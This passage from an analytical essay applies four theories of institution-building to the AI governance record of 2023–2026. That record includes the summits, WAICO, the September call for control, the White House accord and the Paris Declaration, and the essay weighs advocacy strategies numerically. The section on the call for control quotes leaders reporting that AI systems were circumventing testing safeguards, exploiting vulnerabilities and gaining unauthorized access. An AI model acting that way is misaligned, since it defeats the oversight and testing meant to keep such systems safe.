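Haas came close to this view when writing about states with little in common. The encyclopedia article says such states will normally protect their sovereignty and cooperate as little as possible, and that only "a sudden realization of common danger" is likely to change this. Its examples are military. NATO set up joint commands, which its founders had not planned, after the Korean War exposed its weakness. The Organization of American States agreed on joint action only when one of its own members posed an obvious threat.

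In both cases, countries united against someone else. An AI attack by one power on the other would probably strengthen each group separately. A body that included both powers would more likely follow an accident that frightened both governments and neither could blame on the other.

The founding-moment view also has limits outside the settings in which scholars developed it. Many of its best-known cases concern national politics, such as European party systems and Latin American labour movements. The winners of a national crisis can pass a law that binds their opponents, whereas a treaty binds only the governments that accept it, and most treaties allow them to leave. The global organizations of the 1940s also had an unusual advantage. The victors of a world war founded them, and the war had left what Mattli calls a leading state, one far richer than the other victors and willing to pay much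 of the cost. An AI accident would create demand for an institution but would not settle which country should lead it.

The founding-moment view therefore explains how the United States and China might create a body together better than it explains how that body would develop. If the body's first rules proved hard to change, they could soon be out of date. Spillover would be one way to improve them, but the conditions that supported it in Europe would still be missing. Chinese companies would be unable to campaign for wider powers, and developers would have no court in which to test the rules. Such a body would probably stay about as strong as its founders had made it, unless another shock led both governments to change it.

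## Which account fits the AI bodies created so far?

Since November 2023, governments and AI companies have held four large summits, made several sets of promises and signed a treaty founding one new organization. None of this has given anyone international authority over frontier AI. That alone does little to show which of the four accounts fits, because all of them allow for years of weak arrangements before a central body appears. Better evidence comes from who took part in each step, what prompted it and what it obliged the participants to do.

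| Step | United States and China | Powers | Trigger | Main driver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley summit, 1–2 November 2023 | Both, with 26 other countries and the EU | None | New chatbots and scientists' warnings | Britain |
| Seoul summit, 21–22 May 2024 | The United States, with 16 companies making separate promises | Voluntary promises | A follow-up agreed at Bletchley | Britain and South Korea |
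| Paris summit, 10–11 February 2025 | China | None | The next date in the series | France and India |
| New Delhi summit, February 2026 | Both | None | The next date in the series | India |
| WAICO treaty, 16 July 2026 | China, with 28 other countries | A council and secretariat that coordinate members | A Chinese proposal of July 2025 | China |
| Call for control, 21 September 2026 | Neither | None | AI incidents, and warnings from scientists and executives | Norway and Finland |
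| White House accord, 29 September 2026 | The United States, with AI companies | Voluntary promises, including outside audits | Probably the same alarm | The US government |
| Paris Declaration, 9 November 2026 | Neither | Voluntary promises under national oversight | Serious incidents, and earlier commitments | Probably France |

The only texts that both the United States and China signed, at Bletchley and New Delhi, required nothing of them. No step has bound either government to something it opposed. The state-interest view fits this pattern best, but it hasn't faced a hard test, because nobody has yet offered the two governments a detailed inspection treaty and seen them refuse.

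### The summits, from Bletchley to New Delhi

The British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, called the first AI summit a year after the release of ChatGPT. There had been no disaster. At the summit, 28 countries and the EU acknowledged that frontier AI could cause catastrophic harm and agreed to keep meeting. Britain and the United States announced the first of the government testing institutes that later formed a network.

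In Seoul, sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and China's Zhipu, promised to publish their safety rules. Each would define the level of risk it considered intolerable, and would not develop or release a model if it could not keep the risk below that level. But the companies set their own limits, and no government or organization could penalize them for breaking these promises.

Up to this point the series looked like the start of spillover, because one meeting had led to new testing institutes, company commitments and a plan for the institutes to work together. France then shifted the focus, calling its meeting the AI Action Summit and devoting much of it to investment and public benefits. The United States and Britain refused to sign the final statement. The main themes in New Delhi were development and access.

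In Schmitter's terms this is closest to spill-around, with a wider range of subjects but no more authority. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, a paper by Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026), scores fifteen AI initiatives from 0 to 5 on their formal structure, with one point each for a published charter, permanent staff, funding, decision-making rules, and a fixed list of members. Bletchley and Seoul each score 2.

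The promises made in Seoul had more effect on domestic law. In 2025 California passed a law that requires large developers to publish safety frameworks much like the ones companies had promised. Legislators can turn a voluntary practice into a duty fairly easily when the main companies already follow it. The California law is a kind of layering, but it strengthened an American state and created no international authority.

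### What the Shanghai treaty allows WAICO to do

On 26 July 2025 (CGTN, 2026), China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed WAICO at a conference in Shanghai. Ministers and other representatives of 29 countries signed the treaty on 16 July 2026. According to Stan (2026), no country had formally announced before then that it would join. Eight more countries signed on 30 and 31 July (Fudan University, *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives*, 2026).

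WAICO was founded quickly, but its founding did not follow an upheaval. At the opening of the conference the next day, Guterres called it a "natural development" of the Global AI Governance Initiative that Xi Jinping had proposed in 2023, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). The founding-moment view does little to explain an organization that a powerful government planned in a fairly quiet period and opened on schedule.

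According to Magliveras, the treaty's third article limits WAICO to civilian AI and gives it six functions. WAICO is to match countries that need AI with countries that can supply it, help members train people, encourage joint research and open-source models, and align members' strategies, rules and technical standards. It is also to promote convergence with the UN's work and cooperate with other organizations.

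Measured against the three tasks of a central AI body, this comes to very little:

- On standards, members "align and coordinate" what they have. Magliveras suggests that WAICO could produce legally binding guidelines without a new treaty, but none of the six functions clearly obliges a government or company to follow them.
- On verification, the list contains nothing. WAICO has no stated right to inspect a developer, test a model or demand a document.
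- On convening, the Council holds an annual plenary session. The functions do not include calling states together when a model becomes more dangerous.

WAICO also shows that a body's formal structure is a poor guide to its authority. Guey and colleagues, who wrote before the signing, gave the proposed organization 1 out of 5. The treaty now provides for a secretariat, voting rules, members and a way of raising money, so WAICO would score 4 or 5 on the same scale. The EU's AI Act scores 5, but it also lets the European Commission fine developers.

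The state-interest view most easily explains why China created WAICO. Guey and colleagues, most of whom work at Tsinghua University in Beijing, describe WAICO's creation as competitive regime creation, in which governments dissatisfied with existing institutions build new ones to contest their rules. WAICO is open to any state and puts development first, whereas Western-led AI bodies tend to select members by shared values and concentrate on rights and safety.

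András Hárs, in Ludovika's *WAICO emerges* (2026), sees a wider pattern in which China works through organizations where it can gain influence, such as the WHO, and sets up its own where Western governments will not give up their leading positions, as it did with the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank. WAICO differs from the bank in that there was no established AI regulator for China to be shut out of.

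There is also a case for gradual change. In CEIAS's *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), the researcher Veronika Blablová says WAICO mostly brings together projects China was already running with individual countries. She suggests that norms might spread as members adopt Chinese models and infrastructure, rather than through formal documents. If a member's hospitals and ministries came to depend on those models, it would have a practical reason to want common safety rules for them. That would be spillover, though hard to separate from Chinese influence.

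The Council can also create subsidiary bodies, and one of the treaty's purposes is to address AI risks collectively. Members could therefore convert WAICO into something stronger without rewriting its aims, much as the OECD's members did. But China has by far the strongest developers of any member. An inspectorate would mostly inspect Chinese companies for governments that joined to get Chinese technology and training, so neither China nor those governments have much reason to ask for one.

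China's legislature ratified the treaty on 6 November, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026). EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026) reports that China was the first of 38 founding members to ratify; SESEC's earlier list had 37. The treaty then needed two more ratifications to take effect.

### Two routes in one sentence

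Of the steps in the table, the September call is the one most openly justified by a shock. In the text published by the President of the Republic of Finland, the leaders who issued the call explained its timing by saying that AI systems had recently been "circumventing testing safeguards, exploiting vulnerabilities and gaining unauthorized access to real-world systems". They also cited warnings from scientists and executives that development could outpace efforts to manage the risks.

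The leaders asked companies for mandatory testing before release and for independent evaluation, and asked governments to share reports of serious incidents. They also asked UN member states to "build on existing international mechanisms and explore creating an international ...". The first half of that request describes gradual change or spillover, and the second half describes founding a new body. "Explore" is the weaker verb, since a government could explore creating an institution for years without deciding anything. The leaders did not offer to draft a treaty, host talks or pay for them.

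This wording was probably meant to let governments with different plans sign the same call, rather than to express a theory. Xinhua reported that Kazakhstan's president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, said in Shanghai in July that WAICO could become a leading institution for global AI. He signed the call two months later. Singapore's foreign minister proposed a UN framework convention five days after the call appeared. Kenya and South Africa belong both to WAICO and to the group behind the call, so the two camps are less separate than they look.

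The signatories came from 20 countries and the European Commission. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, lists the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India as absent. The call's trigger supports the founding-moment view, because incidents moved governments to ask for an institution. But its result supports the state-interest view, because the United States and China, whose developers the institution would have to oversee, did not join the call.

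### Washington's accord and its talks with Beijing

On 22 September, the day after the call appeared, President Trump told the UN General Assembly that he rejected any international scheme to govern AI. Aguirre (2026), who heads a group that campaigns for strict AI rules, reports this in *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*. A week later the president signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments by AI companies. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX then agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, and that minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by the end of January 2027.

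The US government thus accepted that leading developers needed outside checks, and arranged for them at home. This fits the state-interest view well, but it may also make a treaty harder to get. In the earlier example of two countries bargaining over inspections, acting alone was worth 6 points to the stronger country, and the two settled on level 2. If a good domestic scheme raised the value of acting alone to 7 points, they would settle on level 1.5.

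A neofunctionalist could draw the opposite conclusion, because American companies that pay for audits have two reasons to lobby for common rules. They will want their foreign rivals to pay for audits too, and they will not want to repeat each audit for every country they sell in. So far there is little sign of this lobbying succeeding, and the president's speech suggests it would meet resistance.

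The talks between the United States and China have produced even less formal structure. Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2023 to open a dialogue on AI, and officials met in Geneva in May 2024. That November the two leaders affirmed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The statement was sensible, but it gave neither side a way to check on the other, and both presumably intended to keep humans in control anyway.

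By 2026 the subject had moved closer to trade and theft. US officials accuse Chinese companies of industrial-scale distillation, which means training their models on the outputs of American ones. *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (Reuters, 2026) reports that Chinese officials defended this as a standard technique when the two governments held talks in July. In three years the dialogue has not become a regular institution with a wider agenda, which counts against spillover. But it did continue under two American presidents with very different views on AI, and a shared fear of accidents could still give it a purpose.

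### Does the Paris Declaration build on Seoul?

The governments and companies that signed in Paris on 9 November said that earlier efforts had "laid the groundwork". In the text on Government.nl, they name five: the G7's Hiroshima process, the Seoul commitments, a G7 meeting in Evian, a Security Council meeting on 23 September and the call for control. Diplomats routinely open a declaration by listing previous ones, so the list alone is weak evidence of spillover. Neofunctionalists would need to show that a problem with the earlier arrangements created the demand for the Paris one.

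The step from Seoul to Paris comes close to spillover, because a gap in the first arrangement seems to have shaped the second. The Seoul commitments let each company choose its own tests and limits, so outsiders could not easily compare the results. In Paris the signatories agreed to publish non-sensitive findings in a standard format "to ensure comparability", and to work towards a common framework for evaluation. They also promised to comply with safety standards that national authorities set or recognize.

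The list of signatories suggests that Seoul did not create a group of companies with a stake in common rules. If it had, most of them would probably have signed again, but only five of the sixteen did: Anthropic, Cohere, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Google and Meta did not sign, nor did any Chinese developer. Four of the nine governments, Britain, France, Japan and Sierra Leone, had not been among the leaders behind the call, although they now cited it as groundwork.

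The promises vary in strength. Developers committed to having ways to shut down models under their control, even during training and internal use, which rules about public release don't cover. They agreed to support independent evaluation only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in line with existing practice. Any new authority goes to national regulators.

Moravcsik's test for spillover is whether governments would have signed anyway. In this case they might well have, because the incidents of 2026 gave them enough reason to want shared warnings and better tests even without the promises made in Seoul. The most reasonable reading is that governments acted out of recent alarm and took some of the content from those promises. The Seoul promises therefore resemble the IAEA's guidelines before Chernobyl more than the first stage of a self-reinforcing process.

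### Was 2026 a critical juncture?

By Capoccia and Kelemen's definition, 2026 was a critical juncture for a central AI body only if leaders had much more influence than usual over whether one was founded. Public alarm therefore matters only if it loosened the usual constraints on leaders.

Companies that would have to submit to inspections are normally an obstacle to a treaty. But Aguirre reports that on 23 September the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face, Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Clément Delangue, went to the Security Council and asked for international cooperation, common testing standards and better disclosure of incidents. In the same week, twenty governments and the European Commission put a new institution on the agenda. The White House took up outside audits. Each of these developments would have been surprising a year earlier.

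The most important constraints stayed in place. The American president publicly rejected an international scheme when pressure for one was highest. China did not sign the call and later ratified a treaty for an organization without inspectors. The United States and the European Union were on the losing side when a UN committee voted on AI governance in late November. Altman, Amodei and Delangue had also asked for common standards, which is much less than asking for an organization that can enforce them.

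2026 also does not look like a near miss, which would count as a critical juncture too. Leaders had no agreed draft to accept or reject, and there was no conference at which one vote could have changed the result. The IAEA's Board called for treaty talks less than four weeks after Chernobyl. Eleven weeks after the call for control, governments do not appear to have opened negotiations on the institution it described.

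Neither account, then, fits a central AI body. In Soifer's terms, the permissive conditions were partly present, because company resistance weakened and many middle-sized countries changed their position. But there was no productive condition, such as a leader in Washington or Beijing willing to push for a treaty.

This judgement could be wrong in two ways. The period may not be over, and another incident could make the autumn of 2026 look like its first months. The White House or the Chinese leadership may also have seriously considered a joint body in private, which historians would learn only from the archives.

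The same events could be a critical juncture for American oversight of AI companies, which may have changed more in the autumn than in the previous three years. But the commitments are voluntary, so a later president could let them lapse, and it is too early to say that they will last.

### What to look for in 2027

The White House standards are due in January, the UN's Global Dialogue meets in May, and Switzerland is due to host the next AI summit. WAICO will begin to operate if two more members ratify. The table lists developments that would help show which account fits best.

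| Account | Would favour it | Would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Founding-moment | After a new shock, Washington and Beijing open talks within months on powers that both had refused in 2026 | Both treat an incident as grave, and a ready proposal still goes nowhere |
| Spillover | Companies and testing institutes ask for common access rules because the results promised in Paris cannot be compared | The Paris signatories publish their findings, are satisfied, and ask for nothing more |
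| Gradual-change | States give the UN panel a right to request data, or WAICO's Council sets up a committee that tests models | Existing bodies gain more subjects and meetings but no new obligations |
| State-interest | The two powers agree on a bilateral arrangement, such as an incident hotline, that costs neither much | Either accepts inspections it had opposed, with no change in its own risks or bargaining position |

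Britain's presidency of the G20 may provide the clearest test of these accounts. Its prime minister, Andy Burnham, said in September that he wanted to broker a global AI agreement during the presidency, Stanciuc reports. The United States and China are both members, so they would have to take a position on the same text. If they sign only after negotiators remove verification, the state-interest view will have passed its hardest test so far. If verification stays in, a frightening incident shortly before the meeting would point to a founding moment as the reason, while pressure from companies tired of conflicting audits would point to spillover.

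## What each view advises now

People who want a central AI body have to decide what to work on before anyone knows which account is right. A foundation with money for ten staff could have them lobby for a treaty, help existing forums work together, draft emergency texts or campaign for new laws in Washington. Campaigners and researchers already back each of these strategies, though few cite theories of institutions.

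### Four strategies

Andrea Miotti, founder of the campaign group ControlAI, wants governments to ban superintelligence, meaning AI vastly more capable than humans, as soon as possible. In *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, Miotti (2026) argues that governments could monitor a ban today because the supply chain for advanced AI chips depends on a few companies and the data centres that house the chips are visible by satellite. But better algorithms and smaller hardware could make monitoring impossible within a few years, so a treaty prompted by a later crisis might come too late to work. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026) make a similar point about the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft agreement.

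The founding-moment view supports part of this strategy, because a body's first design tends to last and so is worth getting right. But it also implies that the leading powers will refuse without a shock, and Miotti concedes that there is "minimal appetite in Washington for international cooperation". Miotti's proposals also put other steps before an international body. The draft treaty in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) would first limit the computing power that developers may use, with talks on an enforcement agency to follow. *A Narrow Path*, which Miotti co-wrote, puts national laws before international institutions.

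Roberts and colleagues recommended in 2024 that governments strengthen existing forums, so that work can continue in one while another is deadlocked. They wanted an expert body to set common goals, and suggested the OECD as a stopgap. Many states regard the OECD as unrepresentative, so the G20 could give it specific tasks, as it has done on international tax. This advice suits the gradual-change view and, if the forums expose problems they cannot solve, the spillover view.

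They oppose an "IAEA for AI" because AI is a loosely defined field without the physical bottlenecks of nuclear materials, and because such a body would need unprecedented access to private companies. Miotti's point about chips answers part of this objection. A body that dealt only with frontier models would also need access to far fewer companies than one that regulated every use of AI.

The record of existing forums is mixed. When Roberts and colleagues wrote, fewer than a quarter of the countries that had adopted UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics had worked with UNESCO to apply it. The Bennett School (2026) examined 1,041 policy documents from nine international bodies and found shared priorities despite different approaches. But governments that share a priority can interpret it differently. All G20 members endorse fairness in AI, yet the EU restricts facial recognition while China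 permits systems that identify people's ethnicity.

Wilkinson and colleagues at Chatham House advise governments to prepare for a crisis. They recommend draft treaties, back-channels between experts in rival countries, and ways to shut down dangerous models. They also want AI safety institutes to have formal emergency roles, with the conditions for using them set in advance. Much of this would strengthen existing bodies, so it overlaps with the advice from Roberts and colleagues.

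On the state-interest view, the first job is to change what the US and Chinese governments want. Campaigners for national laws are attempting part of this. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reports on bills in the United States and Britain. More than 70 British MPs and peers asked the prime minister to support a ban, but the government said a ban was not the right approach (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*).

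Aguirre wants every country to license AI developers and exclude companies that do not meet basic safety requirements. If several large markets did this, acting alone would become less attractive to the United States. In the earlier bargaining example, cutting the value of acting alone from 6 points to 4 would raise the agreed level of inspections from 2 to 3. But a country that shut out the leading models would lose their benefits, and Washington might retaliate with tariffs. It is also unclear what foreign campaigners could do to change Beijing's position.

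### The case for and against a central body

All four strategies leave open whether one body should govern AI. In *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020) address this question by drawing on the history of trade, environmental and other international rules. They treat centralization as a matter of degree. Trade is highly centralized under the World Trade Organization (WTO), while environmental policy has hundreds of separate agreements.

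A central body can have more influence than several separate ones, even outside its own field. Negotiators of some environmental treaties, for example, have avoided trade measures for fear of clashing with WTO rules. A central body can also prevent contradictions between agreements. The ozone treaty encouraged industry to switch to greenhouse gases that the Kigali Amendment later limited. A single forum is also cheaper to attend, which matters most to poor countries and small campaign groups.

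Cihon and colleagues counter that large negotiations take a long time. In 1947, 19 countries needed eight months to agree on cutting tariffs by 26 per cent. The trade round that began in 1986 involved 125 parties and took 91 months to cut tariffs by 38 per cent. This comparison overstates how much the number of parties slows talks, since the later round also covered services and intellectual property. Cihon and colleagues also expect talks on a new technology to be slow if a few states have much more at stake than others, or if companies know much more than governments, and both conditions hold for AI.

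Governments also have to choose between wide membership and strict rules. The negotiators of the 2015 Paris climate agreement kept its legal obligations light so that the American president could join without the Senate's consent, and the United States later left anyway. Fragmentation can avoid this problem, because a reluctant power may join a narrow agreement when it would refuse a comprehensive one. It can also let that power take each issue to whichever forum suits it best.

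A central body may be easier to capture because lobbyists have only one target, although the largest companies can afford to attend every forum even if there are many. If a prominent body failed in public, governments might reject better proposals afterwards. If it survived but was ineffective, it could become "a blockade against better efforts". Cihon and colleagues conclude that an adaptable body with a manageable mandate could be worth having, but that a badly designed body governments could not replace would be worse than fragmentation.

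Their study gives examples of each danger but cannot show how common it is. They also warn that centralization may be the wrong remedy if the real obstacle is rivalry between states. The events of 2026 support this warning, since disagreement in Washington and Beijing stopped a central body well before the design stage.

### The strategies with assumed numbers

Nobody knows the true probabilities, but simple arithmetic can show what the choice depends on. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance each year that a crisis window opens. The chance of at least one in five years is then 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41 per cent. Suppose also that the chance of governments founding a central body in that window is 10 per cent if they are unprepared and 30 per cent if they are prepared. Counting only the first window, preparation raises the overall chance of a body from about 4 to 12 per cent.

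Suppose the gradual route requires governments to take five steps, one a year: common tests, shared results, access to models, security rules and binding inspections. If each step has an 80 per cent chance of succeeding once the previous one has, the chance of completing all five is 0.8⁵, or 33 per cent. The table shows how other assumptions change the comparison.

| Assumption | Prepared for a crisis | Gradual route |
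|---|---|---|
| Starting numbers | 12% | 33% |
| One obstacle decides all five steps, and there is an 80% chance of overcoming it | 12% | 80% |
| Each step provokes opposition, so the chances fall from 80% to 70%, 60%, 50% and 40% | 12% | 7% |
| The first four steps are easy (98% each) and the last is hard (8%) | 12% | 7% |
| A body founded after two years would be too late | 6% | 0% |

The gradual route does best if success in the early steps shows that governments are willing to take the later ones. It does worse than preparation if early success alarms voters or companies, as integration did in Europe, or if governments agree to everything except inspections. The fourth row seems closest to the evidence from AI so far, because the two leading powers have accepted talks and statements but no compulsory checks. In that case, making the first four steps certain would raise the overall chance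 of success only from 7 to 8 per cent, whereas raising the chance of the last step from 8 to 20 per cent would raise it to 18 per cent. This is a good argument for trying to influence what Washington and Beijing want, even for someone who prefers the gradual route.

A deadline also changes the ranking. If only the next two years count, the chance of a crisis window falls to 19 per cent, preparation adds about 4 points instead of 8, and the five-step route cannot finish in time. Treaty campaigners can therefore accept that their chances are low and still think seeking a treaty now is the best option, if the other strategies would produce one only after monitoring had become impossible.

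The 33 per cent is the total chance that the gradual route succeeds, while the 8 points are how much extra work on preparation adds. If each of the five steps had a 75 per cent chance without extra work, raising that to 80 per cent would add 9 points to the total, about as much as preparation adds. If each step already had a 78 per cent chance, raising it to 80 per cent would add only 4 points.

Some strategies also make others more valuable. Suppose campaigners changed opinion in the two capitals enough to raise the annual chance of a crisis window from 10 to 15 per cent. That would add about 1.5 points if governments were unprepared and more than 4 if they were prepared. A foundation might therefore do better to split its money than to put it all into the strategy that looks best alone.

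### Does a weak early body help or block?

The strategies conflict most over whether to set up a weak body now. Such a body might have the staff, data and meeting place that governments need in a crisis, but it might also let them say they have already dealt with the problem.

The IAEA is a good example of a weak body that helped. Governments founded it in 1957, but Roberts and colleagues note that it gained substantial powers only after governments concluded the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968. They use this history to show how hard the IAEA would be to copy. This history also shows the value of starting early, since the treaty's negotiators could assign compliance checks to an agency that already had inspectors. World trade rules developed in a similar way, although governments took nearly fifty years to get from a provisional agreement to the WTO.

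On the Ecopolitics Podcast, the political scientist Radoslav Dimitrov describes the opposite outcome, in which governments sometimes create an empty institution and then answer demands for real policy by saying "We don't need anything else". The UN Forum on Forests fits this description. Governments failed to agree on a forest convention in 1992 and created the forum in 2000 as a place for discussion. In 2007 they adopted an explicitly non-binding agreement, and there is still no global forest treaty.

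However, a government that uses a forum as an excuse might have refused a treaty anyway. Showing that the forum blocked a treaty would require evidence that pressure for one was close to succeeding and that the forum relieved that pressure. Dimitrov's argument is plausible, but such evidence is hard to find.

A weak body is more likely to help a stronger one form if its staff do work that governments would need in an emergency, such as testing models or investigating accidents. The chances also improve if the leading powers are members and if the body can take on new tasks without a new treaty. It is more likely to block a stronger organization if its name suggests more authority than it has, if one member can veto any growth, or if its staff and members would lose status to the stronger organization.

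By these standards, the national testing institutes and their network are the safest investment, because their skills would be useful to almost any later body. WAICO is riskier. Guey and colleagues found that its planned design accepted thin common standards in exchange for wide membership. WAICO also has "World" in its name, and China could cite it as proof that a global organization already exists. The United States is not a member, so it could not easily use that excuse, but it could point to the audits under the White House accord.

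The danger that a weak body will get in the way of a strong one matters more when governments are likely to found the strong body anyway. Suppose they had a 10 per cent chance of founding a strong body in a crisis if no weak body existed, 30 per cent if a weak body existed and helped, and 2 per cent if it got in the way. The weak body would then be worth founding if it had at least a 29 per cent chance of helping. If those three chances were instead 40, 60 and 8 per cent, it would need a 62 per cent chance of helping. Those who think a strong treaty is close should therefore worry most about weak substitutes. In late 2026 such a treaty does not look close, which favours founding useful weak bodies, provided governments can change them later.

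### Making a body easier to correct

Cihon and colleagues suggest periodic renegotiation, modular expansion, rules based on principles, and sunset clauses, which end an arrangement on a set date unless members renew it. The details of a review clause matter. Members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty had to decide after 25 years whether to extend it. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a draft ban on superintelligence, notes that they extended it indefinitely in 1995. The five recognized nuclear powers kept their special status, so the review did not correct the treaty's most contested feature.

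If a body continues unless members agree to change it, those who benefit from the existing rules can keep them by refusing to agree. If it expires unless members renew it, any state with a veto can end it by doing nothing. One compromise is to let the body continue but have certain powers or privileges lapse. For example, the United States and China could each have a veto over inspections for the first eight years, and then lose it unless three quarters of the members voted to renew it. The two governments might refuse such a clause, but they would accept it more readily before they knew how useful the veto would be.

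Easy amendment matters most for technical rules. Under the ozone treaty, two thirds of the members can tighten limits on chemicals the treaty already covers, if majorities of both developed and developing countries agree. The new limits bind every member without another ratification. An AI treaty could handle computing thresholds and required tests the same way. Schiff (2026), in *Future Trends in Global AI Governance*, gives the example of the EU's AI Act, which had been in preparation for years when generative AI became popular in late 2022. Officials rewrote the draft quickly, but Schiff expects major changes to be harder now that the Act is law.

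A body that is easy to strengthen may also be easy to weaken, as with the network of testing institutes. Founders could reduce this risk by making inspectors' right of access hard to remove and the list of what they inspect easy to revise.

Open membership stops a founding group from permanently excluding others, but it can lower standards if newcomers negotiate their own terms. The EU guards against this by requiring candidates to adopt its existing law before they join. An AI body that started without China or the United States could likewise publish its conditions for joining and keep a council seat open for each. This would work only if the rules had not been written to favour the founders' own companies, because a power that had no part in writing them would check for that.

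Dividing a treaty into separate modules limits the damage if one fails. The *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, a proposal from a Canadian think tank, would leave low-risk AI to national governments, set common standards and licensing for higher risks, and ban systems that pose an extreme risk until developers can make them safe. If talks on the ban collapsed, the standards could still take effect. But if the easy modules come first, governments may sign only those.

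### Steps that are useful under all four accounts

Governments could start by agreeing on what counts as a serious AI incident and what a report should contain. In a crisis, negotiators could turn that agreement into a binding duty to report, as they did with the IAEA's guidelines after Chernobyl. In quieter times, an existing forum could collect the reports without a new treaty, and the reports might reveal problems that national regulators could not solve alone. They would also give the United States and China better evidence of what they lose by acting alone.

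Researchers could work on ways to check what a developer has done without seeing its secrets. Wilkinson and colleagues write that China cannot accept outside access to its companies' training processes or model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. A method that revealed how much computing a training run had used, and nothing else, would make inspections easier to accept. A central body could use it, or the United States and China could use it to check on each other directly.

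Scientists and officials could also do more to build a shared understanding of the risks. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) argued that, as with climate change, a shared scientific understanding is an important first step towards collective action. Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* reports that leading scientists from China and the West have jointly called for agreements on emergency preparedness and an international body to bring AI safety authorities together. Regular contact between these authorities would be useful even if no such body were created, because officials who already knew one another could quickly find out whether an incident was an accident or an attack.

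Finally, someone should monitor whether the existing forums are enough. Cihon and colleagues propose checking whether the forums' rules conflict, whether the forums work together and whether they fill gaps without prompting, and suggest that the OECD or a UN coordinating board review the results. A yearly list of tasks that no forum had taken on would help negotiators in a crisis and give supporters of gradual reform something specific to ask for. If the same gap, such as the lack of any right to inspect a frontier developer, appeared three years in a row, it would be much harder to argue that the existing forums only needed more time.
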